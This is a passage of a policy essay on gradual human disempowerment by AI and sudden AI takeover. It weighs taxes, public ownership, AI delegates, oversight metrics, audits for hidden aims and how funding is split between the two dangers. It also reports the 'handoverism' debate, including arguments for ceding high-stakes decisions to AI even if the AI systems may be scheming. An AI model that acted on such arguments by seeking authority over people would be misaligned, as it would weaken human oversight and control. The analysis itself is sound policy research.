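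For Jedlička, this is good evidence that people will mobilise and politicians will respond within about a year. That is fast enough for every row of the table above. The evidence doesn't test Kulveit and colleagues' main claim, because Americans in 2026 still had their votes and most of their jobs. The mobilisation also hasn't yet produced a lasting correction. Hinojosa takes office in January 2027 and will face a legislature with a Republican majority. In the sort of countermobilisation Jedlička expects, at least one Texas lawmaker has already asked for a special session to limit her emergency powers before she takes office, according to Fox 4's *Gina Hinojosa's victory in Texas governor's race a historic shift*.

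The revolt is also smaller than the headlines suggest. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) counts about 266,000 votes on the local measures, 77% of them for restrictions. By comparison, more than 100 million Americans voted in the 2022 midterms. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports a national exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But respondents to a Wisconsin poll, which also found strong opposition, ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

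Many of these voters were worried about electricity bills, water and noise, not about losing influence to machines. Some may have had both in mind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres also represent people's fear that AI will replace them. Still, data centres are unusually easy to oppose because they are large and visible, they affect particular neighbours, and their owners need permission to build them. A bank needs no planning permission to let AI decide who gets a loan, and its customers may not know that it does.

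Blocking a data centre also doesn't stop people from using AI. Some analysts cited by Free Press Journal expect developers to move their projects to other states, and many say slower construction in the United States needn't mean weaker demand for AI computing. If an Ohio town bans data centres, an employer there can still replace its clerks with software running in another state.

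## Interventions that change when the danger is gradual

To protect people's influence, a policy has to interrupt one of the steps by which they lose it. Local bans on data centres mostly don't do this, and neither do most measures against a sudden takeover, because they were designed to find or contain a dangerous AI system. The ratings in the last column below are rough judgements, since nobody has tested most of these policies against either danger.

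| Intervention | Against a sudden takeover | Against gradual disempowerment | Value when the danger is gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on hidden aims in AI models | May find the system that would take over | Helps mainly by making AI advisers trustworthy | Less |
| Protecting models from theft | Preserves a developer's lead, and so its time for safety work | Doesn't stop firms replacing their staff | Less |
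| Pauses and international agreements | Give researchers time | Give legislators time, if they also slow the use of AI | About the same |
| Tests before release | Can catch a dangerous model | Have to cover many systems and the organisations that use them | Different in design |
| Measures of human influence | May come too late to warn anyone | Help people notice a loss while they can reverse it | More |
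| Taxes on AI income and shared ownership | Almost no effect | Replace lost income, and perhaps some lost control | More |
| AI delegates for ordinary people | Risky if the delegates share the fault | Help people bargain and notice threats | More |
| Stronger democratic and legal institutions | Help mainly beforehand, by governing developers | Keep people in important decisions | More |
| Limits on concentrated power | Leave an AI system more organisations to defeat | Stop economic power from becoming political power | More |
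| Resilience to shocks | Limits the damage, but may not stop a superintelligence | Stops a crisis from causing a collapse | More |

### Tests that cover more than one model

Before a model is released, testers usually check what it could do, such as help someone plan a cyberattack. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) point out in a RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, that these tests leave out what happens to human decision-making once organisations use the model.

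Some harms don't exist until many organisations use the same model. Suppose three banks each use a different model to screen loan applications, and each model wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, only one good applicant in 8,000 will be rejected by all three banks. If the banks all buy the same model, they will reject the same people, and one good applicant in 20 will be rejected by all three. A tester who examined one model before its release would find a 5% error rate in both cases.

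Aligning each AI system with its user wouldn't prevent such harms. A landlord's AI might do exactly what he wants and work out the highest rent each tenant will pay. If every landlord in a city has one, tenants lose much of their bargaining power even though no system is faulty. The Breakthrough Journal essay makes a similar objection to the concept of misalignment, calling it incoherent because it assumes a single human will when people in fact disagree. That goes too far, because a model that secretly breaks its developer's rules is faulty even if people disagree about rents. But the essay is right that aligning each AI with whoever pays for it can't settle conflicts between people.

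Testers would therefore have to study groups of AI systems together with the organisations that use them. They could simulate a market in which hundreds of AI agents act for different firms. Developers could also release a model to one industry first and measure the effects before releasing it more widely. Simulations are cheaper, but AI models usually stand in for the people, so a trial in one real industry would provide better evidence. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

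### Measures of human influence

Moon and Boudreaux draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide, to show what a measure of human influence might look like for a single institution. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people.

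Take a five-member committee that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of these. The table counts them as AI systems replace people:

| People and AI systems on the committee | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
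| 2 and 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The third replacement gives the AI systems a majority of the committee's seats. Until then, the people on the committee can outvote them. Afterwards, the people can't decide anything without an AI system's vote, including whether to take the seats back. A useful warning threshold would therefore be two seats, when the committee still seems to be working normally. The threshold might need to be lower if the AI systems run on the same model and always vote together, because two of them would then need only one person's vote to win.

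Counting seats would miss agenda control, Moon and Boudreaux's term for AI systems choosing which options people see. Five committee members choosing among three proposals have little influence if an AI has already discarded fifty others. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles.

If officials used to override 20% of an AI's recommendations and now override 2%, the AI may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking. Some airports test whether X-ray screeners are paying attention by inserting fake images of weapons. A ministry could likewise plant bad recommendations and agree in advance to reduce the AI's role if staff catch fewer than, say, 80% of them. Adoption figures can also be misread, and *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests supplementing them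 with interviews of the people who use the AI.

Measuring human influence could save time, although it would not restore any influence by itself. In the earlier example of a public that loses 20% of its leverage a year, good statistics could eliminate the two years that people took to notice the problem. The correction would then take three years instead of five, and would barely succeed. But governments and companies would have to publish the statistics, and a government that benefits from the loss has little reason to do so.

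### Taxing AI income

If wages fall, governments lose revenue just as more people need help. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. Across developed countries, taxes on labour provide nearly half of government revenue, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*.

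A simple example shows how high a replacement tax would have to be. Suppose national income is 100 and the government collects 16, of which 12 comes from labour and 4 from capital. Labour receives 57% of income, the share that ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, uses in its own model. The average tax rate is then about 21% on labour income and 9.3% on capital income. If labour income falls to L while total income stays at 100, the tax rate on capital that keeps revenue at 16 is

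(16 − 0.2105L) / (100 − L).

The last column assumes that companies can move 30% of capital income out of the government's reach:

| Labour's share of income | Revenue if tax rates don't change | Tax rate on capital that keeps revenue at 16 | Rate if 30% of capital income escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 16.0 | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| 47% | 14.8 | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 11.7 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| 0% | 9.3 | 16.0% | 22.9% |

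Even if wages vanished, a 16% tax on all capital income would raise as much revenue as before. When income moves from wages to profits, the government can keep revenue steady by taxing that income at the same 21% rate as when it was wages. This fits the view in Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that closing the gap between taxes on capital and labour would probably help the budget more than a narrow tax on AI.

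Growth would make the task easier. With labour's share at 47% and tax rates unchanged, revenue would return to 16 if the economy were 8% larger. In ITIF's model, labour's share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in one year to reduce revenue at all, and growth would make up the loss by the second year. The share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. But the economy couldn't run without workers in that period, so the average is a poor guide to how fast the share would fall if it could.

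Near-term forecasts also suggest that governments won't run out of money soon. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to US federal revenue by 2030, a rise of 3.3%. The gain would be smaller if more income went to capital, because the top federal tax rate is 37% on labour income and 21% on corporate profits (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). Inequality could help the budget, since rich households pay higher tax rates. According to World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, if faster productivity growth raised the incomes of only the richest fifth of households, US federal debt after thirty years would be lower by 49% of GDP than otherwise.

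The more serious problem for human influence is that a tax on AI profits could give a state enough revenue to ignore a general strike. So the type of tax matters, as well as how much it raises.

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends relying mainly on consumption taxes once AI has displaced most labour. They would tax the chatbot a person uses at home, but not the chips and robots a firm uses in production, because taxing those would discourage investment. They don't discuss another advantage of a consumption tax, which is that a government funded by what people spend still needs people to have money. On the other hand, someone who wants to slow the replacement of workers might welcome a robot tax because it discourages investment in robots. Korinek and Lockwood say they consider taxes only as a way to raise revenue. Korinek discloses an unpaid position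 on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

Taxes on consumption would fail in turn if AI systems ran companies and put nearly all the proceeds into more data centres and power stations, because people would buy very little of what the economy produced. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose an annual tax on the AI systems' capital. They treat this capital like a forest, where cutting more now leaves less to cut later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals people's discount rate, which measures how much more they value having something a year sooner. Economists often put it at about 4%. But a government could collect the capital tax only if it still had power over the companies, so it would need to establish that power much earlier.

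### Owning part of the companies

Public ownership could give people a share of AI profits before wages fall. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in their shares. It would apply to companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). According to The Next Web (2026), the shares would go into a public fund that Sanders expects to be worth about $7 trillion and that would pay out 5% a year. That is about $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American.

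OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake to the Trump administration well before that, according to Fortune (2026). Under the version he and his colleagues outlined, each leading AI company would contribute 5% of its shares (Quartz, 2026). At the same valuation, a 5% stake in the companies in Sanders's bill would pay each American about $100 a year. Such an arrangement might need an act of Congress, and it wasn't clear whether the other companies would agree. President Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a national wealth fund, but none existed by the time of Sanders's bill, according to Columbia Gorge News.

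Neither payment would replace a wage, so the votes that come with the shares could matter more than the dividend. An owner with half the votes could stop a company from building systems to suppress protest. But officials, not citizens, would probably cast those votes. The government would also profit whenever the companies it regulates replaced workers, which would give it a reason to regulate them less.

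The model for the OpenAI proposal is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has paid residents a dividend from the state's oil wealth since 1982. The fund has lasted for decades, but its owners have limited control over it. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Alaskans could at least vote him out, but a dividend is much less secure if its recipients have no other leverage.

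Korinek and Lockwood favour public investment in AI companies as a form of insurance, because it pays little if AI stalls and a great deal if AI transforms the economy. That argument is strongest for buying shares early, because AI companies will be in a good position to refuse to sell once they fund most of the government.

### AI delegates for ordinary people

One proposal in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) is to give every person a capable AI representative that works only for them. It would invest their savings as skillfully as anyone else's are invested, advise them when they seem to be making a mistake, and warn them if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government. Greenblatt thinks this would mostly solve the problem if people got these representatives while they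 still had power to use. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend such delegates, but Kulveit doesn't think they would be enough.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, asks whether companies and states would have AI representatives too. They surely would, and they could pay for much more computing power. Today a clever person who sues a large company can sometimes outwit its better-paid lawyers, who are still human. A cheap AI model may have no such chance against an expensive one. A company's AI systems can also share information and follow one plan, while the representatives of a million citizens would each have different instructions.

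Public defenders are a useful precedent for AI delegates. Since 1963, American courts have had to provide lawyers for poor people accused of serious crimes, and this protects many defendants who would otherwise have no lawyer. But many public defenders have far too many cases, and prosecutors usually have more resources. AI delegates could fail in the same way if a government guaranteed one to everyone but paid only for weak ones.

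Delegates might help most with organising. If a landlord overcharges 10,000 tenants by $50 a month each, few will find it worth suing alone. Their delegates could find each other within minutes and pool $10 from each tenant, which would pay for a $100,000 legal case. These tenants all want the same thing, though Kulveit is right that agents with different goals may struggle to cooperate. Nobody yet knows how well AI systems of unequal ability bargain with each other. Kulveit's research group tried to study this, but cut the experiments to almost nothing for lack of funding.

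A critic of Greenblatt's proposal argued that delegates might become useful to ordinary people too late. While AI models are still weak, the people with the most skill and money get the most out of them, so delegates wouldn't help ordinary people catch up. By the time the models are good enough for skill not to matter, most people may already have lost their jobs and their leverage. The critic also asked what a delegate could do for a worker with nothing left to bargain with, and expected governments to first demand that delegates obey the law and then rewrite the law.

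Another commenter replied that "the powers that be" are not a single group. Parties, companies and agencies compete, and some would gain from defending people's delegates. That seems right while the competitors need public support. Introducing delegates early, with a legal duty of loyalty like a lawyer's, would help even if the first ones weren't very good.

### Laws that keep people in decisions

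Kulveit proposes a state that serves its citizens, with institutions designed to preserve their influence. A law can keep people involved in important decisions even when machines would be cheaper. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. On the five-member committee, for example, the law might require at least three members to be human.

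The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already contains a rule of this kind, giving people a right, with some exceptions, not to face important decisions made only by a machine. Companies can try to get round this by having a person approve whatever the machine recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court limited this tactic by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

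Courts can't check every office, though. An official who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so the office might comply with the law without anyone having thought carefully about any of them. A better rule would also limit how many cases one person may handle and require tests with planted errors. These requirements would make the work slower and more expensive, so companies and ministries would press for exemptions.

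Organisations could also practise working without AI. Moon and Boudreaux suggest checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people with the right skills. A pensions ministry could spend a week each year paying pensions without its AI system, much as hospitals test their backup generators. If the test failed, the ministry would learn how dependent it was while it still had experienced staff to train others.

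Protecting existing decisions may not be enough if elected politicians come to depend on AI companies. A citizens' assembly is one way to give ordinary people a say that doesn't depend on their money or labour. Ireland's assembly, which had 99 randomly chosen members and was chaired by a judge, recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. A similar assembly could review which government decisions AI may make. It would fail if parliament could ignore it, or if the assembly's members relied on AI systems to tell them what the options were.

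### Limits on concentrated power

A few AI companies could gain political power from owning the models that everyone else needs. Greenblatt doubts that all humans would lose power gradually but thinks a small group might well end up with much of it. His preferred remedy is mandatory interoperability, which would require an AI company to let other organisations retrain its models in depth, either through an inspected interface or by giving copies to secure third parties. Those organisations would then compete to offer versions more loyal to their users.

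This would give the public some of the benefits of openly published models without letting criminals or foreign states copy the models. Companies could still charge for access and might earn about as much as before. Legislators would also have to stop companies from using their terms of service to keep control. The system would need some safeguard against biological weapons, and whoever ran that safeguard would have some power to refuse customers, so Greenblatt wants its rules to be narrow and open to inspection.

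His critics question how much power this would take from the companies, which would still collect the profits and could keep their most advanced models for themselves. One reply is that competition among the retrained versions might lower prices. Greenblatt also wants companies to release models more often, so that the public's AI is never far behind theirs. Even a few months' lead would help a company considerably if it used an unreleased model to build the next one.

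Telephone networks are among his precedents. In 1996 the US Congress required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. The companies fought the rules in court, and regulators had withdrawn many of them within about ten years. AI companies could do the same, and they would have better legal help, some of it from AI. The law would therefore have a better chance of lasting if it passed before the companies became much richer.

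### Resilience to shocks

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, blackouts turn into a collapse. Resilience measures could stop a shock from escalating in this way. These measures include repairing vulnerable software, detecting new diseases early and keeping financial markets able to absorb a shock.

Resilience depends partly on keeping people who can do the work when computer systems fail. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most services recovered within days, partly because technicians could repair machines by hand and some hospital staff could go back to paper. A hospital that had replaced those people with AI would have taken longer to recover.

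Economic protection would need more redesign. Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, which helps someone who is between jobs but not someone whose occupation has disappeared. Longer support would reduce the risk of unrest and give people time to organise, but it would not restore the bargaining power they had as workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think resilience should be the main approach to AI risk, ahead of restrictions on who may have powerful models. They give several reasons:

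- Restrictions are hard to enforce, because the cost of training a model with any given ability keeps falling.
- If only a few companies may offer powerful models, everyone will depend on those companies, and one fault could do damage everywhere.
- Defences often work better further downstream. A model that writes a polite email can't tell whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, but an email filter or a bank may be able to.
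- Better security and public health are worth having even if forecasts about AI turn out to be wrong.

The Breakthrough Journal essay supports a similar approach. It finds that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the measures needed are less sweeping and more readily available.

These are good arguments for spending more on resilience, but weaker ones for relying on it. Resilience works only if people survive a failure and can respond. A successful takeover would leave nobody able to repair the damage, and an engineered disease could spread for months before a vaccine was ready. In a gradual loss, people might recover from every shock and still lose influence, because each recovery could involve more automation. For example, a bank might respond to a cyberattack by replacing the employee who clicked on the malicious link with an AI system, which would make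 the bank safer but leave it with one fewer human employee.

Some restrictions also build resilience. A law that requires human judges restricts how courts use AI without limiting who may build it, and it keeps judges in place who could take over if the software failed. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to limits on access to models, so they could accept many of the restrictions that matter most for gradual disempowerment.

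### Disagreement about what to do first

Douglas, who wrote the disempowerment paper with Kulveit and others, later listed research projects for people who want to help. The projects include finding indicators of human influence, studying how earlier technologies such as the printing press shifted power, and simulating societies of AI agents. Douglas also wants a theory of how to align a civilisation with its people when it also shapes what they want. He expects bureaucratic rules against disempowerment to fail in the long run but considers them crucial in the short run.

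Greenblatt favours more direct measures, namely interoperability, AI representatives and greater public awareness of what AI can do. He wrote his proposals in about an hour and a half and doesn't consider gradual disempowerment the most important risk. He thinks advocating democracy and redistribution is good but probably less effective at present, and that a theory of civilisation is so hard to develop that people should leave it to their AI representatives. That last suggestion is risky, because if AI systems work out how much power people should keep, people will need some way to judge the answer.

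The two disagree most clearly about AI that assists people instead of replacing them. Douglas wants benchmarks that score a person and an AI working together, so that developers compete to build AI that works well with people. He thinks the period when such teams outperform AI alone is especially valuable for getting things done and so worth extending. Greenblatt replies that full automation would soon follow anyway. He argues that companies already have huge incentives to make AI useful to workers, and that the easiest way is to make AI more capable in general, which could bring full automation sooner.

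Chess partly supports Greenblatt's view. For some years after computers could beat the world champion, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but that advantage had mostly disappeared by the late 2010s. But a game with fixed rules is an easy case for machines, and Douglas says human involvement matters much more in some tasks than in others. A human judge or minister may be worth keeping even if a person working with AI is slower than AI alone. Rudolf Laine, who helped develop the idea of the intelligence curse, adds that the kind of AI people build depends a good deal on what developers believe and choose to pursue. If he is right, better benchmarks could change the direction of research, though their effect would be small if AI went from assisting people to fully replacing them within a year or two.

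80,000 Hours says the best interventions are still unclear and guesses that most people who want to help should do research to understand the problem better. It also takes seriously the possibilities that advanced AI will help people solve the problem anyway, or that there are no good solutions. This view is reasonable given that nobody has yet measured the loss of human influence, though research has little effect unless somebody eventually acts on it.

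Davidson would postpone much of the work on the gradual danger. He argues that people will understand it far better once it has begun, and will have powerful AI to help them respond, whereas a takeover may leave no time. His argument is convincing for details such as the best tax on AI systems' capital, which economists can work out later with better data. It is much less convincing for a law that keeps human officers in command of the police. Parliament can pass that law fairly easily while the officers are human, but might not be able to enforce it after machines have replaced them.

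## Dividing effort when both dangers are possible

A funder who takes Davidson's advice still has to decide how much work on the gradual danger to postpone. Given numbers for its inputs, the funder can use the three-factor formula to compare the value of the next dollar spent on each danger. Even invented numbers help show which inputs matter most.

In a hypothetical case, the risk of takeover is 10%, and doubling the effort against it would remove 5% of that risk, or 0.5 percentage points. The risk of a permanent gradual loss is 5%, and doubling the effort against it would remove only 2% of that risk, or 0.1 points. The gradual danger is then both less likely and less solvable. But if its field is one twentieth the size, doubling the effort costs one twentieth as much, so each dollar removes four times as much risk there. A dollar would remove the same amount of risk in either field if doubling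 the effort removed only 0.5% of the gradual risk.

The smaller field's advantage shrinks as it grows. If each doubling of a field's spending removes a fixed number of points of risk, the best split is proportional to those numbers, which here means five dollars for preventing takeover for every dollar for preventing gradual loss. If the world spends $100 million on takeover and $5 million on gradual loss, new money should go to gradual loss until that field reaches $20 million, when an extra dollar would reduce risk equally in either field. If total spending doubled to $210 million, the best split would be $175 million and $35 million, so most of the new money would still go to preventing takeover.

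### People and money in each field

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that around 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, while only tens work directly on stopping AI from concentrating power. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, also knows of only a few dozen people working on power concentration, and fewer who do it full-time. But power concentration, in which a small group keeps control while everyone else loses it, is a related but separate problem.

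Nobody seems to have counted the people who work on gradual disempowerment itself. 80,000 Hours names four organisations where someone might study it, and one of them is mainly a funder. If 20 to 50 people work on it, the field is between one fiftieth and one twentieth the size of alignment research.

Money is even harder to divide. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which an online grant-making platform updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders. Their giving adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026:

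| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion | The 2026 figure covers catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | It had not published a list of its grants by November |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | The estimate has changed a lot |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The 2026 figure is an upper limit |
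| Nine others | $67 million | $302 million | Some money may appear twice, and two have no 2025 figure |

The bulletin's July edition had put Longview's 2026 giving at about $350 million, by doubling its total up to June. The totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. They don't show how much goes to preventing takeover, since "AI safety" includes work on misuse, AI welfare and the effects of AI on young people.

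How much money goes to gradual disempowerment depends on what one counts. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on the health, economic and policy consequences of transformative AI (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). Google's charitable arm added $15 million for think tanks and universities (Johnson, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*, 2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers up to $10 million for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents, which bears on both dangers.

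Even if all of this counted, it would be only 2–3% of the bulletin's total for 2026, and much of it may have little to do with preserving human influence. One twentieth is therefore a generous guess at the field's relative size. If the field is one fiftieth the size, work on the gradual danger would do ten times as much good per dollar in the invented case, and the two kinds of work would do equal good per dollar if doubling the field removed 0.2% of the gradual risk.

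A field can also be small because nobody knows what work to fund. Todd says there are no convincing proposals yet for preventing gradual disempowerment, although he thinks the right person could have an even greater impact by pioneering this work than by joining an established field. In an online comment, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, considers work on takeover still underfunded and calls gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready". He adds that the two may need different skills, in which case moving people between them would achieve less than the formula implies.

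A little effort seems to achieve a lot. Douglas thinks a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the open research projects in 10 to 20 hours. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours about a conference he helped organise on whether any stable and good society is possible after human-level AI. One speaker argued that competition between states limits how much they can spend on their citizens, and another researcher responded with a model in which two rival powers still spend a lot on welfare. Neither result settles the question, but Duvenaud was pleased that the first claim was clear enough to rebut.

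Far more money may be coming. The Next Web reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy, which could pay out $37 billion a year. That is twenty times the bulletin's total for 2026, though much of it would presumably go to other causes. An essay from The Counterfactual argues that expanding today's fellowships and research organisations would not be enough to solve AI safety. If so, both fields would soon need new projects more than they need additional funding.

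This money also creates a conflict of interest, because the people who study AI companies would depend on fortunes made from those companies. When Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit AI company, it normally gives its shares to a malaria charity so that its policy grants don't affect its own wealth.

### How each danger affects the other

A gradual loss of influence matters only if people avoid a takeover. If T is the risk of takeover and G is the risk of a permanent gradual loss in a world without one, the chance of avoiding both is

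(1 − T)(1 − G).

With the same invented returns, the relative value of a dollar spent on the gradual danger falls quickly as takeover becomes more likely:

| Risk of takeover | Good done per dollar on the gradual danger, relative to takeover |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 times as much |
| 25% | 1.3 times as much |
| 50% | 0.4 times as much |
| 75% | 0.14 times as much |

An extra dollar does equal good against either danger when the risk of takeover is about 30%. Someone who expects AI development to be as fast and careless as in Christiano's 50% case should therefore put the next dollar into preventing takeover, even though that field is twenty times larger. The table assumes that a doubling always removes 5% of the takeover risk, but if the risk is high because alignment is nearly impossible, the same dollar might achieve much less.

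If a takeover would happen within three years, a ten-year programme to strengthen the courts would come too late to help. In worlds where the programme could help, people would have more time to start it. This supports Davidson's advice to postpone much of the work.

Weakened institutions would make a takeover easier to carry out, because a ministry that depends on an AI system can't safely switch it off. Say there is a 40% chance that institutions weaken this much, and that this would raise the risk of takeover from 8% to 13%. The average risk is still 10%. If doubling the work on the gradual danger cut that 40% chance by 2%, to 39.2%, it would lower the takeover risk by 0.04 percentage points. The work's direct benefit is about 0.09 points, so this side effect would increase its value by almost half.

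Alignment research may also help with the gradual danger, if aligned AI systems defend people's influence. Like Kulveit, Duvenaud doubts that this would be enough. He compares people with AI representatives to monkeys who have human representatives and live in a valuable forest beside a city. The representatives are honest and can see the city growing, but can't earn as much as humans who work only for themselves. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell the forest, and they then run out of money paying rent.

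In the analogy, the monkeys begin with little power over the city, whereas people still own and govern nearly everything. If there is a 50% chance that aligned AI would solve the gradual danger anyway, separate work on it is worth half as much.

### Casper's case against alignment research

Some work that lowers one risk could raise the other. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, told Shapira that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He puts the probability of doom at 5–10%, and worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies using extremely powerful AI while the public becomes enfeebled. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed its creators would make those companies stronger.

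Casper also supports a pause on building more powerful systems, and his position is much easier to defend if there is one. Without a pause, halting alignment research would leave companies building the same systems with less idea of how to control them. Shapira objected that he already struggles to persuade people that AI is dangerous and that alignment teams do too little, and he doesn't want to have to tell them that those teams are harmful too.

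In the invented case, doubling the work against takeover lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Suppose all of that work were alignment research, and it raised the risk of permanently concentrated power by more than 0.5 points. Casper would then be right to oppose it if the two outcomes were equally bad. Many people would consider an AI takeover worse, since a small group of humans might still decide to share its power.

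Some alignment research could also restrain companies. Training a model to obey its developer strengthens the developer, but an audit for hidden aims might reveal that the developer has made the model secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. Hadshar considers such audits one of the more tractable defences against concentrated power.

Casper's technical research is on safeguards for models that anyone can download and modify. He tests whether the safeguards still work after someone tampers with a model's internals. If they did, developers could share powerful AI more widely at less risk. A funder who agreed with Casper about the companies could support audits and these safeguards without trying to end alignment research.

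### Handing authority to AI

A more direct conflict arises over the plan to let trusted AI systems take charge, which critics call "handoverism". If well-aligned systems could defend people against misaligned ones better than people could defend themselves, giving the well-aligned systems authority might prevent a hostile takeover, but it might also be the loss of human influence that critics fear.

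The dispute became public in late November 2026, when Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some employees allegedly agree that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this. Axios's evidence included an old product slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

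NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. He noted that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and said the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI. He thinks AI that designs drugs could save many lives, but he would consider limits on AI that builds its own successors or replaces workers too quickly.

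Mowshowitz collected several other responses. Few of the people involved defend a handover, although they disagree about whether anyone has a way to avoid it:

| Who | View |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Democratic institutions should govern, while AI does more of the work |
| Jan Leike (Anthropic) | Rejects what the writer Dean Ball calls a "silent consensus" for handover |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) and Alexandr Wang (Meta) | People should keep authority over society |
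| Boaz Barak (computer scientist) | People should stay in control, with aligned AI helping to monitor misaligned AI |
| "roon" (OpenAI) | Opposing handover is easy in principle, but organisations that embrace AI have been the most successful |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Handover is a bad plan, and the only better one he knows is not to build superintelligence |

Barak's plan requires aligned systems to stay ahead of misaligned ones, and he expects people to lose control if things continue as they are. Mowshowitz points out that the plan would need a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. These companies compete with one another, so their statements are weak evidence about what they would do under pressure.

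In a personal guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. On this view, permanent human control could be the worse mistake, because it might lock in today's moral errors. The argument depends on being able to tell good moral reflection from a gradual drift into values that people would have rejected for good reason.

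*Types of handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. A commenter there asks about a president who makes every decision personally but relies entirely on an AI system's briefings, which seems close to letting the AI decide. Another commenter thinks giving up control may be right if the alternatives are worse, even when there is a serious chance that the AI systems are scheming.

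A lot depends on whether people could take authority back. Suppose that keeping people in charge leaves a 15% risk of takeover because they react too slowly, and that a handover would reduce this to 5%. If there is a probability r that the handover could never be reversed, the total risk would be

5% + 95% × r.

A handover would then lower the total risk only if r were below about 10.5%. Bentham's Bulldog might not count an irreversible handover to wise AI as a loss, but anyone who defines existential catastrophe as humanity losing power over its own future must count it as one.

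*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might hand decisions back, perhaps because they had finished the most urgent tasks or concluded that people had overestimated the danger. By then, people might have forgotten how to govern. A commenter on the essay argues that reviewing an AI's proposals doesn't maintain the skill of making difficult decisions, and that reviewers may not notice their own judgement getting worse. A plan for temporary handover would therefore have to keep some people practised in governing, and couldn't rely on the AI systems' willingness to step aside.

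### Whether to centralise AI development

Merging the leading AI companies into a single project would make restraint easier, at least within one country. No domestic rival could overtake the project if it slowed down, and inspectors would have fewer laboratories to watch. But the merger would also put the most powerful technology under the control of very few people.

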